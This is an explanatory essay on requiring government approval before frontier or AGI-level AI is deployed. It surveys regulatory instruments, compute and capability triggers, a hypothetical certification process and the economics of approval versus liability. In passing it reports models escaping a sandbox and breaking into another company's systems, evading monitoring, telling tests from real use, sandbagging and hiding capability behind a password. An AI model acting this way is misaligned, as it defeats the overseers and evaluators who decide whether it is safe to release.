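# Government approval before deployment of AGI-level AI, and how developers have tried to win over regulators

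## What does it mean to need approval before deployment?

Under approval regulation, a company may not release a product until a public authority has reviewed the evidence and approved it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines this way, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs. Since about 2023, legislators, researchers and several heads of AI companies have proposed something similar for the most capable AI. The proposal became less hypothetical in 2026, when the US government stopped one model that its developer had already released and delayed another.

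The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries, distinguishes a trained model from an AI system, which a developer builds by adding a chat interface, filters, web access and other tools to the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around models such as GPT-5. The distinction matters for approval because a model can have a dangerous ability even when some of the safeguards that keep users from reaching it are only in the system.

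### AGI-level systems and how near they are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses a different definition, and reports describe it differently. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), describes it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes it as human-level cognition across "a broad range of abilities", which a system could have without having every ability of the human mind.

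It is hard to say whether a system counts as AGI partly because AI ability is uneven, or "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues call it. A system may do expert work in one field and fail at something simple in another, so the answer depends on which tasks are counted and whether the system is compared with an ordinary person or the best specialist. The definition has also mattered financially, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once tied some of its terms to the arrival of AGI, though it no longer does. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks it has become a marketing term.

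No law uses an agreed definition of AGI, so a legislator who wrote the term into a statute would invite every developer to argue that its product fell just short. Lawmakers have instead used things they can measure, such as the amount of computation that went into training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the standard that had emerged by then. It acknowledges that this is a stand-in for capability, which governments would rather regulate but which is often unknown until after training, or even after release.

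On timing, the statements from late 2026 range from "already" to 2040:

- On 3 September, at the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said that he personally believed the company had reached AGI and left others to decide for themselves. He ended the briefing, as Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports, with the words of that headline.
- In October Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years. Earlier in the year the figure had been three to five.
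- On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, judged that 2027 would probably bring an AI researcher so good that a company would sooner give up all its human researchers than its automated ones. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.
- On 27 November the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, in a debate that Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted. Erdil still allowed about a 20 per cent chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other debater and a co-author of the *Timelines Update*, put it above 50 per cent.

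These four claims are not directly comparable. Brockman made his while launching a product. The AI Futures forecast relies heavily on one estimate by the evaluator METR, which put progress at Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The group's own models had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an AI-driven speed-up by November, and forecasters who have had to revise their views that much in three months may have to revise them again. Their dates also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though an approval rule might produce one.

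Even the low estimate, a one-in-five chance within about two years, is a risk that a regulator would ordinarily prepare for. Preparation takes time. The FDA's reviewers have decades of practice, and they still have six to ten months to decide on a single new drug. If Hassabis is right, any review of the first AGI-level systems would fall to authorities that already exist or can be set up quickly.

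### Four kinds of deployment

Deployment means making a system available for use, with or without a public launch. Astra's release shows several stages of deployment.

Internal deployment comes first, when the developer's own staff and its other automated systems use the model. OpenAI said that Astra was the first model for which other models had played a significant role in supervising the training. A rule that applied only at the point of sale would not cover such use. It would also not cover accidents like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, when unreleased models under test escaped from a sandbox, a supposedly sealed environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues had warned in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026 that a model can cause harm even with no outside users. Bengio and colleagues add that policymakers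 and the public know particularly little about internal deployment.

The next stage is access for selected partners. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, and OpenAI reserved its strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI had concluded that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Limited access lets defenders use such a tool before attackers get one like it. It also complicates the idea of approving "a model", since an authority might reasonably approve Astra for fifty security teams but not for all paying customers.

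Most people use "release" to mean public access through a service. Users reach the model through an app or through a programming interface that lets other companies build on it. The model stays on machines the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, add a filter or shut the service down. A government that changes its mind can order the developer to do so.

None of that holds once a developer releases the weights, the numbers produced by training that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it, and regulators cannot recall the copies. Regulators can therefore step in later with a hosted service instead of requiring advance approval, but refusing approval for open weights achieves very little unless it happens before release. Someone who holds stolen weights can use them in much the same way. *Certified Safe* (2024),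 a detailed design for approval regulation of frontier AI, compares obtaining the weights to having trained the model without paying for the training. Its scheme therefore starts before training rather than at launch, with an authorisation that depends partly on security.

### Notice, testing and permission

People often say that a government "reviewed" a model, and the word can cover three quite different powers.

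Notice means that the developer tells the government about a model or a planned training run, and perhaps about the protections around it. Notice alone gives officials no right to examine the model or to object.

Testing means that a government body or an outside expert gets access to the model and checks, for instance, whether it can help with a cyberattack or whether a determined user can get past its safeguards. The testers may report what they find and ask for changes, but testing does not by itself require the developer to make them.

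Needing approval means that a developer cannot legally release a model until the authority agrees. Under Belfield's "release gate", the last stage of a process that begins with notice, unsatisfied regulators could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before allowing a model's release. *Certified Safe* similarly defines approval regulation as a ban on marketing a product, and in some cases on developing it, without explicit approval based on experiments that show the product is safe.

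The Astra launch shows how easily the three are confused. Brockman told reporters that the US government had looked at the model and requested no changes, which a casual reader could take for clearance. The government had tested the model and raised no objection, but nobody had given OpenAI permission to release it. OpenAI did not need permission under the American framework of 2026, which, as Constantin points out, is voluntary and expressly disclaims any preclearance. The European Commission's powers to evaluate a model begin only once the model is on the market.

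The boundaries are less clear in practice than on paper. A company that depends on government contracts may treat an official's "suggestion" as an order, so testing can work like a permission requirement even without a statute. A permission rule can also shrink to something close to notice if the authority has too few reviewers and must object by a short deadline to stop a release. The American drug law of 1938 required evidence of safety before sale, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and also required trials of whether drugs work.

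### The developer knows most and gains most

Whichever power a government holds, the developer starts out with most of the evidence, because it knows how it trained the model, which tests it ran and what went wrong. It also has the most to gain from approval. *Certified Safe* treats this as a market failure, because the developer and its users get most of the benefit when a release goes well, while a large accident would harm people who had no part in the decision.

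Publishing everything would not solve the problem, since some details are trade secrets and others would help attackers. Outside assessors can look at confidential material, but mostly on the developer's terms. Brundage and colleagues describe individually negotiated contracts, rarely seen by the public, that let the developer substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. Readers of the result often cannot tell whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding. Several of these writers work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in more assessment, but they are also among the few people with first-hand experience of these arrangements.

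Honesty would not be enough either, because developers don't know everything about their own models. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing could miss a dangerous capability. When OpenAI launched Astra, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than it would have liked in evaluations of whether the model could evade oversight. OpenAI called this decline in monitorability serious but released the model anyway. It deserves credit for volunteering the finding, but under an approval rule, someone outside the company would have decided whether the decline was too serious to allow the release.

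Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may lock in rules that do not work and acting late may leave people exposed to severe harm. Hassabis worries more about acting too early. According to 澎湃新闻, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that legislating before anyone properly understands the technology will almost inevitably produce the wrong regulation, which he considers worse than none. His fear is reasonable, but his own forecast leaves only two or three years to develop that understanding.

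### Where the idea came from

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, argued early for regulation in two blog posts in 2015, before the company existed. *Machine intelligence, part 1* called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and *Machine intelligence, part 2* urged all governments to regulate its development. Altman wanted companies to show regulators their current capabilities from time to time without revealing their methods. Beyond a certain point, he suggested safeguards such as computers with no network connection and a human decision before each round of self-improvement. This was closer to inspection than approval, because he did not propose a licence for release. He also thought the United States would need a new agency because the government had lost the technology industry's trust. Licensing became prominent in 2023,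 when Altman testified to the Senate in favour of it and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in a bipartisan framework. *Certified Safe* lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND among the other supporters of some form of approval. But OpenAI's support for regulation had limits. *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, argued, also in 2023, that trying to stop superintelligence altogether would be risky and difficult, and would require something like a global surveillance regime. According to *Certified Safe*, by August 2024 the debate had left the United States with reporting requirements rather than approval, and no existing model had reached the threshold for reporting.

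Whether approval becomes a real condition of deployment depends on whether a government may refuse a release, what evidence it should use to decide, and whom it will believe. The last question matters because so much of the evidence comes from the company seeking approval.

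## What instruments could a regulator use?

A government that wants a say over a release can choose from many instruments, and approval is one of the heaviest. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, arranged the options in three steps: voluntary self-certification, then penalties for firms that break safety standards, then a licence that a firm needs in advance. They doubted that self-certification would be enough for frontier models, but they thought licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate. The full range is wider, and runs roughly from lightest to heaviest as follows:

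| Instrument | What the developer hands over | Who decides | On refusal or failure | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and notice | Its identity, training plans, large data centres | Nobody; officials only receive information | Fine | Officials may see a danger and lack the power to act |
| Published safety framework | Its own policy on risks and precautions | The developer | Penalty for not publishing, or for breaking the policy | The developer can write lax rules |
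| Government purchasing rules | Test results and assurances | The purchasing agency | No contract | No hold on firms that don't need government customers |
| Required testing | Access to the model | Testers report; the developer decides | Fine, or a delay until testers have finished | Limited access, short deadlines |
| Independent audit | Confidential records, access to staff and models | The auditor gives an opinion | A bad opinion, or none | A narrow brief, or an auditor who wants the next contract |
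| Monitoring and recall | Incident reports, later test results | The regulator | Suspension or withdrawal | No effect on weights that people have downloaded |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Damages after harm; premiums before it | Courts; insurers | Damages; no release without cover | Losses beyond the firm's means; no history for setting premiums |
| Licence for the developer | Evidence on security, staff and procedures | The regulator | No frontier development or sales | A well-run firm can still build a dangerous model |
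| Staged release with conditions | Evidence at each stage, checks on users | The regulator | Access stays at the current stage | Leaks and resold access |
| Approval of each model | Full test evidence and the model itself | The regulator | No release | An incomplete list of requirements |
| Export and chip controls | Information on who holds the chips and where | The export authority | No chips | Smuggling, stockpiles, more efficient training |
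| Moratorium | Proof that no banned work is under way | A legislature or treaty | Shutdown and penalties | Hidden or foreign projects |

### When the developer keeps the decision

Requiring companies to notify the government takes little effort, and most of the stronger instruments depend on it. Belfield proposes that American companies tell their government about large data centres, frontier training runs and large computing jobs for foreign customers. A company could lie, so one proposal is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing. *Certified Safe* rates hidden training as one of the easier problems for a regulator because few data centres can handle a frontier training run.

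Officials can learn from a company's published safety framework which capabilities will lead it to add precautions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. Outsiders can then hold the company to its own policy, for instance by checking whether its cybersecurity was at the promised level when a model reached a given capability. But the company chose the levels itself, and Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe this sort of self-assignment as fast but lacking independent verification. A rule can go a little further by requiring the developer to explain in writing why it went ahead with a release. Some regulatory frameworks already do this, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The developer still decides, but a later inquiry can use the explanation as evidence against it.

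Governments can also use purchasing rules to make the same requests a condition of winning a contract. Anderljung and colleagues mention these rules only briefly, as a way for governments to create demand for outside assurance of high-stakes systems. The pressure on a company depends on how much it wants the contract.

The value of required testing depends heavily on how much access outside testers get to the model. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a score that multiplies each tester's hours by one factor for independence and another for access. An hour with the full weights and internals counts in full, an hour with permission to fine-tune the model (train it further) counts as 0.7, and an hour with only an ordinary outside user's access counts as 0.2. Mehta calls the numbers placeholders, but under them a government team with ordinary access would need five hours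 to match one hour of equally independent testing with full access. Anderljung and colleagues warn that shallow testing can give false assurance.

An independent audit examines a company's practices as well as its models. An audit amounts to permission from a private firm when the law bars a project from going ahead until the auditor signs off, as it does for some large projects in finance and construction. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a whole system based on this idea, called "regulatory markets". As Mehta describes it, governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators, which would compete to oversee developers. The obvious worry is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator.

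### Powers that begin after release

Some dangers appear only once people are using a model. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest a light reassessment every three months or so, another before any large update, and the legal and technical means to withdraw a model quickly. They add that developers should generally not let people depend on a model in ways that would make its sudden withdrawal dangerous. If a hospital can't function without a model, for example, a regulator can't easily use its power to recall it.

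*Certified Safe* argues that a regulator able to force recalls is effectively an approval regulator, since it controls what goes on sale. That is plausible for a hosted model, because a company that expects a recall will probably consult the regulator before release. It is much less plausible for open weights, or for an authority that has never used the power. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries, sensibly distinguishes approval or filing requirements from arrangements for suspension or withdrawal, and both from records of actual intervention.

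Under liability rules, the developer decides whether to release a model and pays if a court holds it responsible for harm. Compulsory insurance moves part of that judgement to before release, since an insurer can block a model by refusing to cover it. Premiums are hard to set, though. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for machine-readable permits, argues that insurers cannot price the risk unless someone authorises individual deployments. Permits alone would still not give insurers a history of losses. The FAA can require the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch to stay at or below 0.0001, but *Certified Safe* considers such precision unattainable for frontier AI.

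### Licences, approvals and conditions

A regulator can license the company or approve its products. A company licence might require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each training run. Anderljung and colleagues compare this with the American programme for dangerous pathogens, under which most holders must register, follow handling rules and submit to inspections. Mehta would add a special category for the largest AI laboratories, modelled on the stricter rules for banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. With company licences, the regulator does not have to review every model in full, but this approach depends on good procedures producing safe models. It also burdens small firms most, so Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidising them.

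Product approval can be broad or narrow. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider applying to AI the approach of American nuclear regulators, who require one permit to build a reactor and another licence to run it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes approving each use of a system separately, after scoring it on risk, alignment, externality (harm to outsiders), control and auditability. This makes sense for a model that is harmless in a language school and dangerous in a power station, but it would produce a very large number of applications. Mark and Scher support approval regulation but fear that the procedures American agencies must follow will be too slow for AI.

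Conditions let the regulator give an answer between yes and no. Anderljung and colleagues sketched four responses to a risk assessment:

- If a model is extremely unlikely to pose severe risks, frontier regulation adds no restrictions. Their example was a chatbot that answers school biology questions.
- If testers find no severe risk but remain notably uncertain, the developer limits who may receive the weights and watches closely for a period, perhaps 12 months.
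- If a model has both safe uses and severely dangerous ones, the developer checks customers' identities, restricts fine-tuning and prohibits some applications. An assistant that helps to design vaccines might also predict which pathogens could escape them.
- If nobody can reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, the developer does not deploy the model, protects it from theft and considers deleting it.

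Toh and Jain instead propose basing access on the type of user. Students could use deliberately limited models anonymously, researchers and businesses would register for stronger ones, and only vetted organisations would get frontier systems, with every use recorded. Someone has to do the vetting, though, and a vetted customer can still leak or resell access.

### Chips and moratoriums

Belfield would make access to advanced chips depend on compliance, so a company that rejected oversight could not gather enough of them to train a frontier model. Internationally, countries could import the best chips only if they met safeguards set by a new AI agency. A registry and random audits would track where the chips went. Few companies make these chips or the equipment used to produce them. Many steps in the supply chain have between one and three suppliers, whereas each item on the control list for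 nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The scheme assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous concentrations of chips. Belfield accepts that much better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the scheme.

A moratorium removes the application process. Enforcing it means showing that nobody is secretly training a banned model, which requires much the same tracking of chips and data centres. Mark and Scher also discuss classifying AI research, as the United States classified nuclear research under the Atomic Energy Act. A limit on large training runs would achieve less each year if published research kept making smaller runs more effective.

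### What should bring a model under the rule?

All these instruments need a test of which models or companies they cover. The most common test is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations by Belfield's figure, twice the European threshold but a fifth of the American one.

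Compute is a practical trigger because a company can state the figure before training starts, inspectors can check it against chips, and only a few companies use enough to reach the threshold. But it is a poor measure of danger. *Certified Safe* gives the example of Gopher, a leading model of 2021, which a model one-fortieth its size outperformed by late 2023. Users can also get more out of a finished model without further training, sometimes just by telling it to reason step by step. Brundage and colleagues cite the compute used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, as a good example of a proxy that went wrong.

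People also disagree about whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. Belfield expects it to rise so that it still covers only a few systems. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let smaller training runs produce the same dangerous abilities. A regulator using compute alone probably can't keep both its caseload and the level of danger steady.

Measured capability is the more direct trigger, but it can't be used for checks before training, and the results may mislead. Mehta points to evidence that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise, which researchers call sandbagging. A dishonest developer could also hide a model's capability, since researchers have shown that a "password-locked" model can imitate a weaker one until someone enters the password. General tests also miss specialised systems. Brundage and colleagues note that a model trained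 on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one field and still score badly overall. They define frontier AI as anything no more than a year behind the best systems on general benchmarks. This standard rises as the best systems improve, but a model that is no safer than before can then drop out of the definition.

Some proposals combine several measures. Mehta multiplies three quantities to estimate how much damage a misaligned model could do:

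Effective Compute-at-Risk = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, scored from 0 to 1 against the most autonomous system seen so far. R is its reach, scored the same way against the most widely deployed model. A powerful model in a sealed laboratory would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value for R above a certain capability. In Toh and Jain's simpler arrangement, compute sets a floor, and tests of dangerous capabilities count most at the boundary of the top tier. This looks like the most workable use of the two triggers, because a regulator can use compute to choose which models to examine and then use the results to decide how strictly to treat them.

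### Where should the developer have to stop?

The other design choice is where to place the gate, the point at which a developer must wait for the regulator's decision. It could come before training, internal use, public access or the release of weights. The regulator would have little evidence at an early gate, but a later one allows more time for something to go wrong before the decision.

A regulator deciding before training has to rely on a forecast, because there is no model to test yet. The main reason to require approval this early is the risk that the model's weights will be stolen. Anderljung and colleagues point out that experimental aircraft in the United States already need a special certificate and fly under restrictions, even though they are still research projects.

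Requiring approval before internal use would cover models that a company never means to sell. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw that a developer might keep a model to itself and use it to create intellectual property, which it could then distribute in other ways. Mehta observes that companies' own staff often get the most capable versions first, yet formal rules largely don't cover purely internal tools. This gap matters more as systems approach AGI level, because a company could do a great deal with an AGI-level system without releasing it. The requirement would also be hard to enforce, since usually only employees would see a violation.

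Public access through a hosted service is the easiest stage to regulate, because officials can test a finished model and still reverse their decision. Releasing a model's weights needs a stricter test. Toh and Jain argue that an evaluation covers only the version that testers saw, not the altered copies that other people make from it. One team removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, with less than $200 of computing. A regulator deciding whether to allow open weights should therefore check whether the safeguards survive a determined attempt to remove them.

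### From notice to approval

Belfield's staged path would introduce these gates gradually. Developers would at first only notify the regulator of a training run, then submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, and later request permission, as with rocket launches and some biological experiments. Requirements to report on security would become fixed standards. Lists of data centres would be followed by usage reports and inspections, and the sharing of test results would be followed by the release gate. Officials could learn from the lighter duties before taking on the heavier ones. But Belfield thought that building all the proposed national and international institutions might take years or decades, which may be longer than Hassabis's forecast allows.

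Anderljung and colleagues had also wanted investment in standards, evaluation methods and staff before any licensing. They feared locking in bad rules too early, and they feared that a regulator without enough experts would be captured by the companies it oversaw.

*Certified Safe*, from August 2024, describes what a full government approval process might look like. Its author, Cole Salvador, based the process mainly on the FAA's certification of aircraft designs and imagined a Federal AI Administration to run it. Suppose a company called Northlight wants to build a model called Heron.

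Northlight reports that it plans to use 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for Heron. The threshold is 10<sup>26</sup>, so Heron needs certification. The company and the agency talk informally about the design and about which features Northlight could show to be safe.

Next, Northlight applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the data, the timetable and the security of its sites, and it forecasts how Heron will perform at several points during training, with a margin of error. Salvador gives the company a reason to forecast accurately. If its forecast is too high, it pays for security it doesn't need, and if its forecast is too low, the agency may stop the run. A board of officials and independent experts checks the application and authorises training.

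A third of the way through the run, Heron already matches the best existing models and is still improving fast. The board pauses the run until Northlight has revised its forecasts and tightened security. Meanwhile, the two sides draw up the "certification basis", a list of requirements that together should make Heron fit for release in a particular setting. Salvador wants these to be as specific as possible. Aviation rules, for example, require emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Because Heron can browse the web by itself, the agency adds a special condition that the model must obey the files on websites that list which pages automated visitors should leave alone.

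After training, Northlight carries out the agreed tests. Agency staff watch some of them, repeat a sample they have kept secret, and run their own tests with full access to the model. They find that a persistent user can get Heron to predict which altered pathogens would escape a vaccine, so Heron fails a requirement. Northlight could change the model, but would then have to repeat a large sample of the tests. It instead asks for a narrower release, with the biology functions open only to vetted laboratories, and the board agrees.

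The agency issues a "model deployment card" that says where Heron may run and with what safeguards. Any other deployment is illegal. Northlight must report incidents, admit inspectors and retest the model as people find new ways to extend its abilities. If inspectors find that the company has dropped a safeguard, the agency can fine it or suspend the certificate.

The board could also have refused to approve Heron. Northlight may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars training the model, and would have been tempted to let its engineers use it secretly. Salvador counts secret internal use among the deep problems of the scheme, along with the possibility that a company gets one model approved and deploys another. Volkswagen did something comparable with 11 million cars, whose software cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. An employee exposed the deception in 2015 by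 defying instructions and telling regulators. Salvador therefore wants protection for whistleblowers. A company caught cheating would also face slower and stricter reviews of its next model, a serious penalty because models go out of date so quickly.

The certification basis is a harder problem because it could fail even if everyone were honest. Aviation regulators wrote their rules after decades of flights and crashes. No one has comparable experience with frontier AI, so Heron could meet every requirement and still cause a kind of harm that nobody had thought to cover.

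## When is approval in advance better than penalties afterwards?

A review like the one Salvador designed for Heron takes time and can still miss a danger. The main alternative is to let the developer release its system, monitor it, and withdraw it or make the developer pay if something goes wrong. Governments treat most products this way. Whether frontier AI should be an exception depends largely on how much of the harm anyone could undo, and on whether the threat of having to pay would change what a developer does before release.

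### A rule for saying yes

Suppose that a system brings society a benefit B if it is safe and does harm H if it is unsafe, and that p is the chance that it is unsafe. Refusing the release leaves everything as it was, which counts as zero. The expected value of releasing the system is

(1 − p) × B − p × H

which is above zero only when

p < B / (B + H)

If the possible harm is as large as the benefit, the regulator should approve any system that is more likely to be safe than not. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the chance that the system is unsafe has to be below about 1%. This threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. An AGI-level system with ten times the benefit and ten times the possible harm of another system therefore has to meet the same one, even if it seems too valuable to hold back.

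Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 10, H is 1,000 and p is 2%. The threshold is 10/1,010, or just under 1%. Because p is above it, the regulator should not allow an untested release. The expected value of that release is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2, compared with 0 for a ban.

A test can improve on both. Suppose 80% of unsafe systems fail it, along with 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 980 are safe and 20 are unsafe. The test passes 882 of the safe systems and 4 of the unsafe ones, so a system that passes has a 4 in 886 chance of being unsafe, or about 0.45%, which is below the threshold. Testing every system and releasing those that pass is worth 0.882 × 10 − 0.004 × 1,000, or about 4.8 per system tested.

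In this example, 98 of the 114 systems that fail are safe, and their developers would have good reason to complain. The regulator is still right to refuse all 114, because 14% of them are unsafe and nobody can tell which ones.

The answer also depends heavily on how good the test is. If it detected only half of the unsafe systems, 10 of the 892 that passed would be unsafe, or 1.1%, and the regulator would do better to refuse them all. If H were a million instead of a thousand, the test would have to detect about 99.96% of unsafe systems for a pass to justify release, which is a very demanding standard for any test of a frontier model.

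### When a release can be undone

So far we have assumed that nobody can limit the harm and that testing doesn't reduce the benefit. Now suppose that the government can withdraw an unsafe system quickly enough to prevent 90% of the harm, and that waiting for the test reduces the benefit by 10%.

| Policy | Harm is permanent, testing takes no time | Withdrawal averts 90% of harm, delay costs a tenth of the benefit |
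|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | −10.2 | 7.8 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then release after a pass | 4.8 | 7.5 |

Releasing first is now slightly better than requiring approval in advance. The system is no safer and the test is just as good, but the remaining harm is only 100, which no longer justifies the delay and wrongful refusals that come with requiring approval.

Small changes in the assumptions would reverse this result, though. If withdrawal averted 80% of the harm instead of 90%, the gate would score 7.1 and withdrawal 5.8. The two policies break even at about 88%. The gate would also be better if withdrawal averted 90% of the harm but the test cost less than about 7% of the benefit.

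The case for approval therefore depends on how much harm would remain after everyone had done their best to stop it. A hosted model that writes faulty code can do a lot of damage, but the developer can fix or remove it and most customers can repair their software. Nobody can recall a pathogen that a model has helped someone to release. Withdrawing a model with open weights prevents almost no harm, so an untested release is still worth −10.2, while requiring approval is worth about 3.9 even after accounting for the delay.

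A 90% figure also depends on the regulator noticing the harm, tracing it to the right model and acting before most of the damage has happened. This might be possible for a slow-moving harm such as bias in hiring software, but probably not for a cyberattack.

### Would the threat of paying be enough?

Liability could in theory make a regulator unnecessary. A developer that received the whole benefit and paid for the whole harm would apply the same rule as society, and it would know more about p than any official. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that decide how far this works in practice:

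- whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk;
- whether the firm could pay for all the harm it did;
- whether anyone would sue it;
- how much each system costs to run.

Liability does well on the first and often on the last, since courts are needed only after an accident, but it can fail badly on the other two.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put part of the argument into mathematics. A firm spends x on care, which lowers the chance of an accident, a(x). An accident does harm h. Society wants the firm to minimise

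x + a(x) × h

but a firm with assets y, which faces a lawsuit with probability q, will instead minimise

x + a(x) × q × min(h, y)

If a firm with $100 billion might do $1 trillion of harm and has an even chance of escaping a lawsuit, it expects to lose $50 billion from an accident, so it will take only as much care as if the harm were a twentieth of its true size. It would take no more care if the harm were $10 trillion, because it can't lose more than it has. Liability is therefore weakest against the largest disasters, which are the main reason for considering approval.

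In Shavell's analysis, the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard to suit the average, which is too strict for some firms and too lax for others. Shavell finds that regulation does better when firms are similar, when they have few assets compared with the harm they could cause, or when they are unlikely to be sued. In most other cases, it is best to combine regulation with liability. The standard can then be lower than under regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits gives the most dangerous firms a reason to exceed it.

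The problem of a single standard is probably less serious for frontier AI than for restaurants, because there are few developers and a regulator could study each one. Paying for the harm is the greater difficulty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether frontier developers would be "judgment-proof", or unable to pay what a court might award, and whether the industry is too big to fail. A company that expected the government to rescue it would have less reason to be careful. Developers may also struggle to get insurance. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) notes that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from their corporate policies.

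Their own objection to penalties applies even to a company with unlimited money. Developers may sincerely believe their systems are safer than other people think, and a regulator cannot observe this belief. In the example, suppose the developer would receive the full benefit of 10 and pay for the full harm of 1,000. Society puts the chance of harm at 2%, but the developer believes it is 0.2%. It expects to gain about 10 and pay 2, so it releases the system untested. A penalty five times as large would stop it, but the regulator would need to know the developer's belief to choose that figure. Under an approval rule, the regulator acts on its own estimate of the risk and doesn't need to know the developer's.

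That is a strong argument for requiring approval in advance if developers tend to be too optimistic, as Guerreiro and colleagues assume, but it is weaker if officials tend to be too pessimistic, because an approval rule lets them block systems that should be deployed.

### Using all three together

Governments usually combine approval, withdrawal and liability. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) uses an economic model to analyze how the three interact. In the model, a firm first tests a product at its own expense, and everyone sees the results. The estimated chance that the product is good rises or falls as evidence arrives. Evidence keeps arriving after launch, but by then people are exposed to the product.

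Society would want the firm to base its decisions on the chance that the product is good. With made-up figures, the firm might abandon the product if that chance fell to 30%, launch it at 90%, and withdraw it after launch if the chance fell to 60%. A launched product could therefore stay on sale with evidence too weak to justify launching it. Left to itself, the firm would skip the tests, launch at once and never withdraw the product, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad.

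Making the firm pay for all the harm would solve this if the firm also received all the benefit. But a good product often helps people who never pay for it, as a vaccine does when it stops a disease from spreading. Full liability then makes the firm give up on testing too early. Henry and colleagues conclude that liability works better than approval when these wider benefits are small, but worse when they are large. If the benefits are very large, Henry and colleagues would drop liability altogether and set somewhat lenient standards for approval and withdrawal, so that firms still find it worthwhile to develop the product.

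Lenient approval with no liability may not suit frontier AI, even though the technology's benefits could spread widely. Companies racing to build frontier models show little sign of needing encouragement. A lenient standard may also still be very demanding if the possible harm is enormous, because "lenient" here means lower than the standard society would choose if it didn't have to encourage research.

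The assumptions also fit AI poorly. They are that test results are public, that the regulator wants only what is best for society, that the firm can always pay, and that harm builds up for as long as the product is on sale, so withdrawing the product stops the harm. But in a single catastrophe, the harm is done before anyone knows about it.

One of their findings supports the claim in *Certified Safe* that a regulator with real power to recall products also influences what firms do before release. A firm that expects the regulator to withdraw a bad product has a reason to do at least some testing, even if testing is expensive, because a product about to be withdrawn is worth almost nothing to it. However, the effects of a company merger appear only after the firms have combined, when separating them is costly. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*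 (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) identifies conditions in which a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision.

### Waiting and learning

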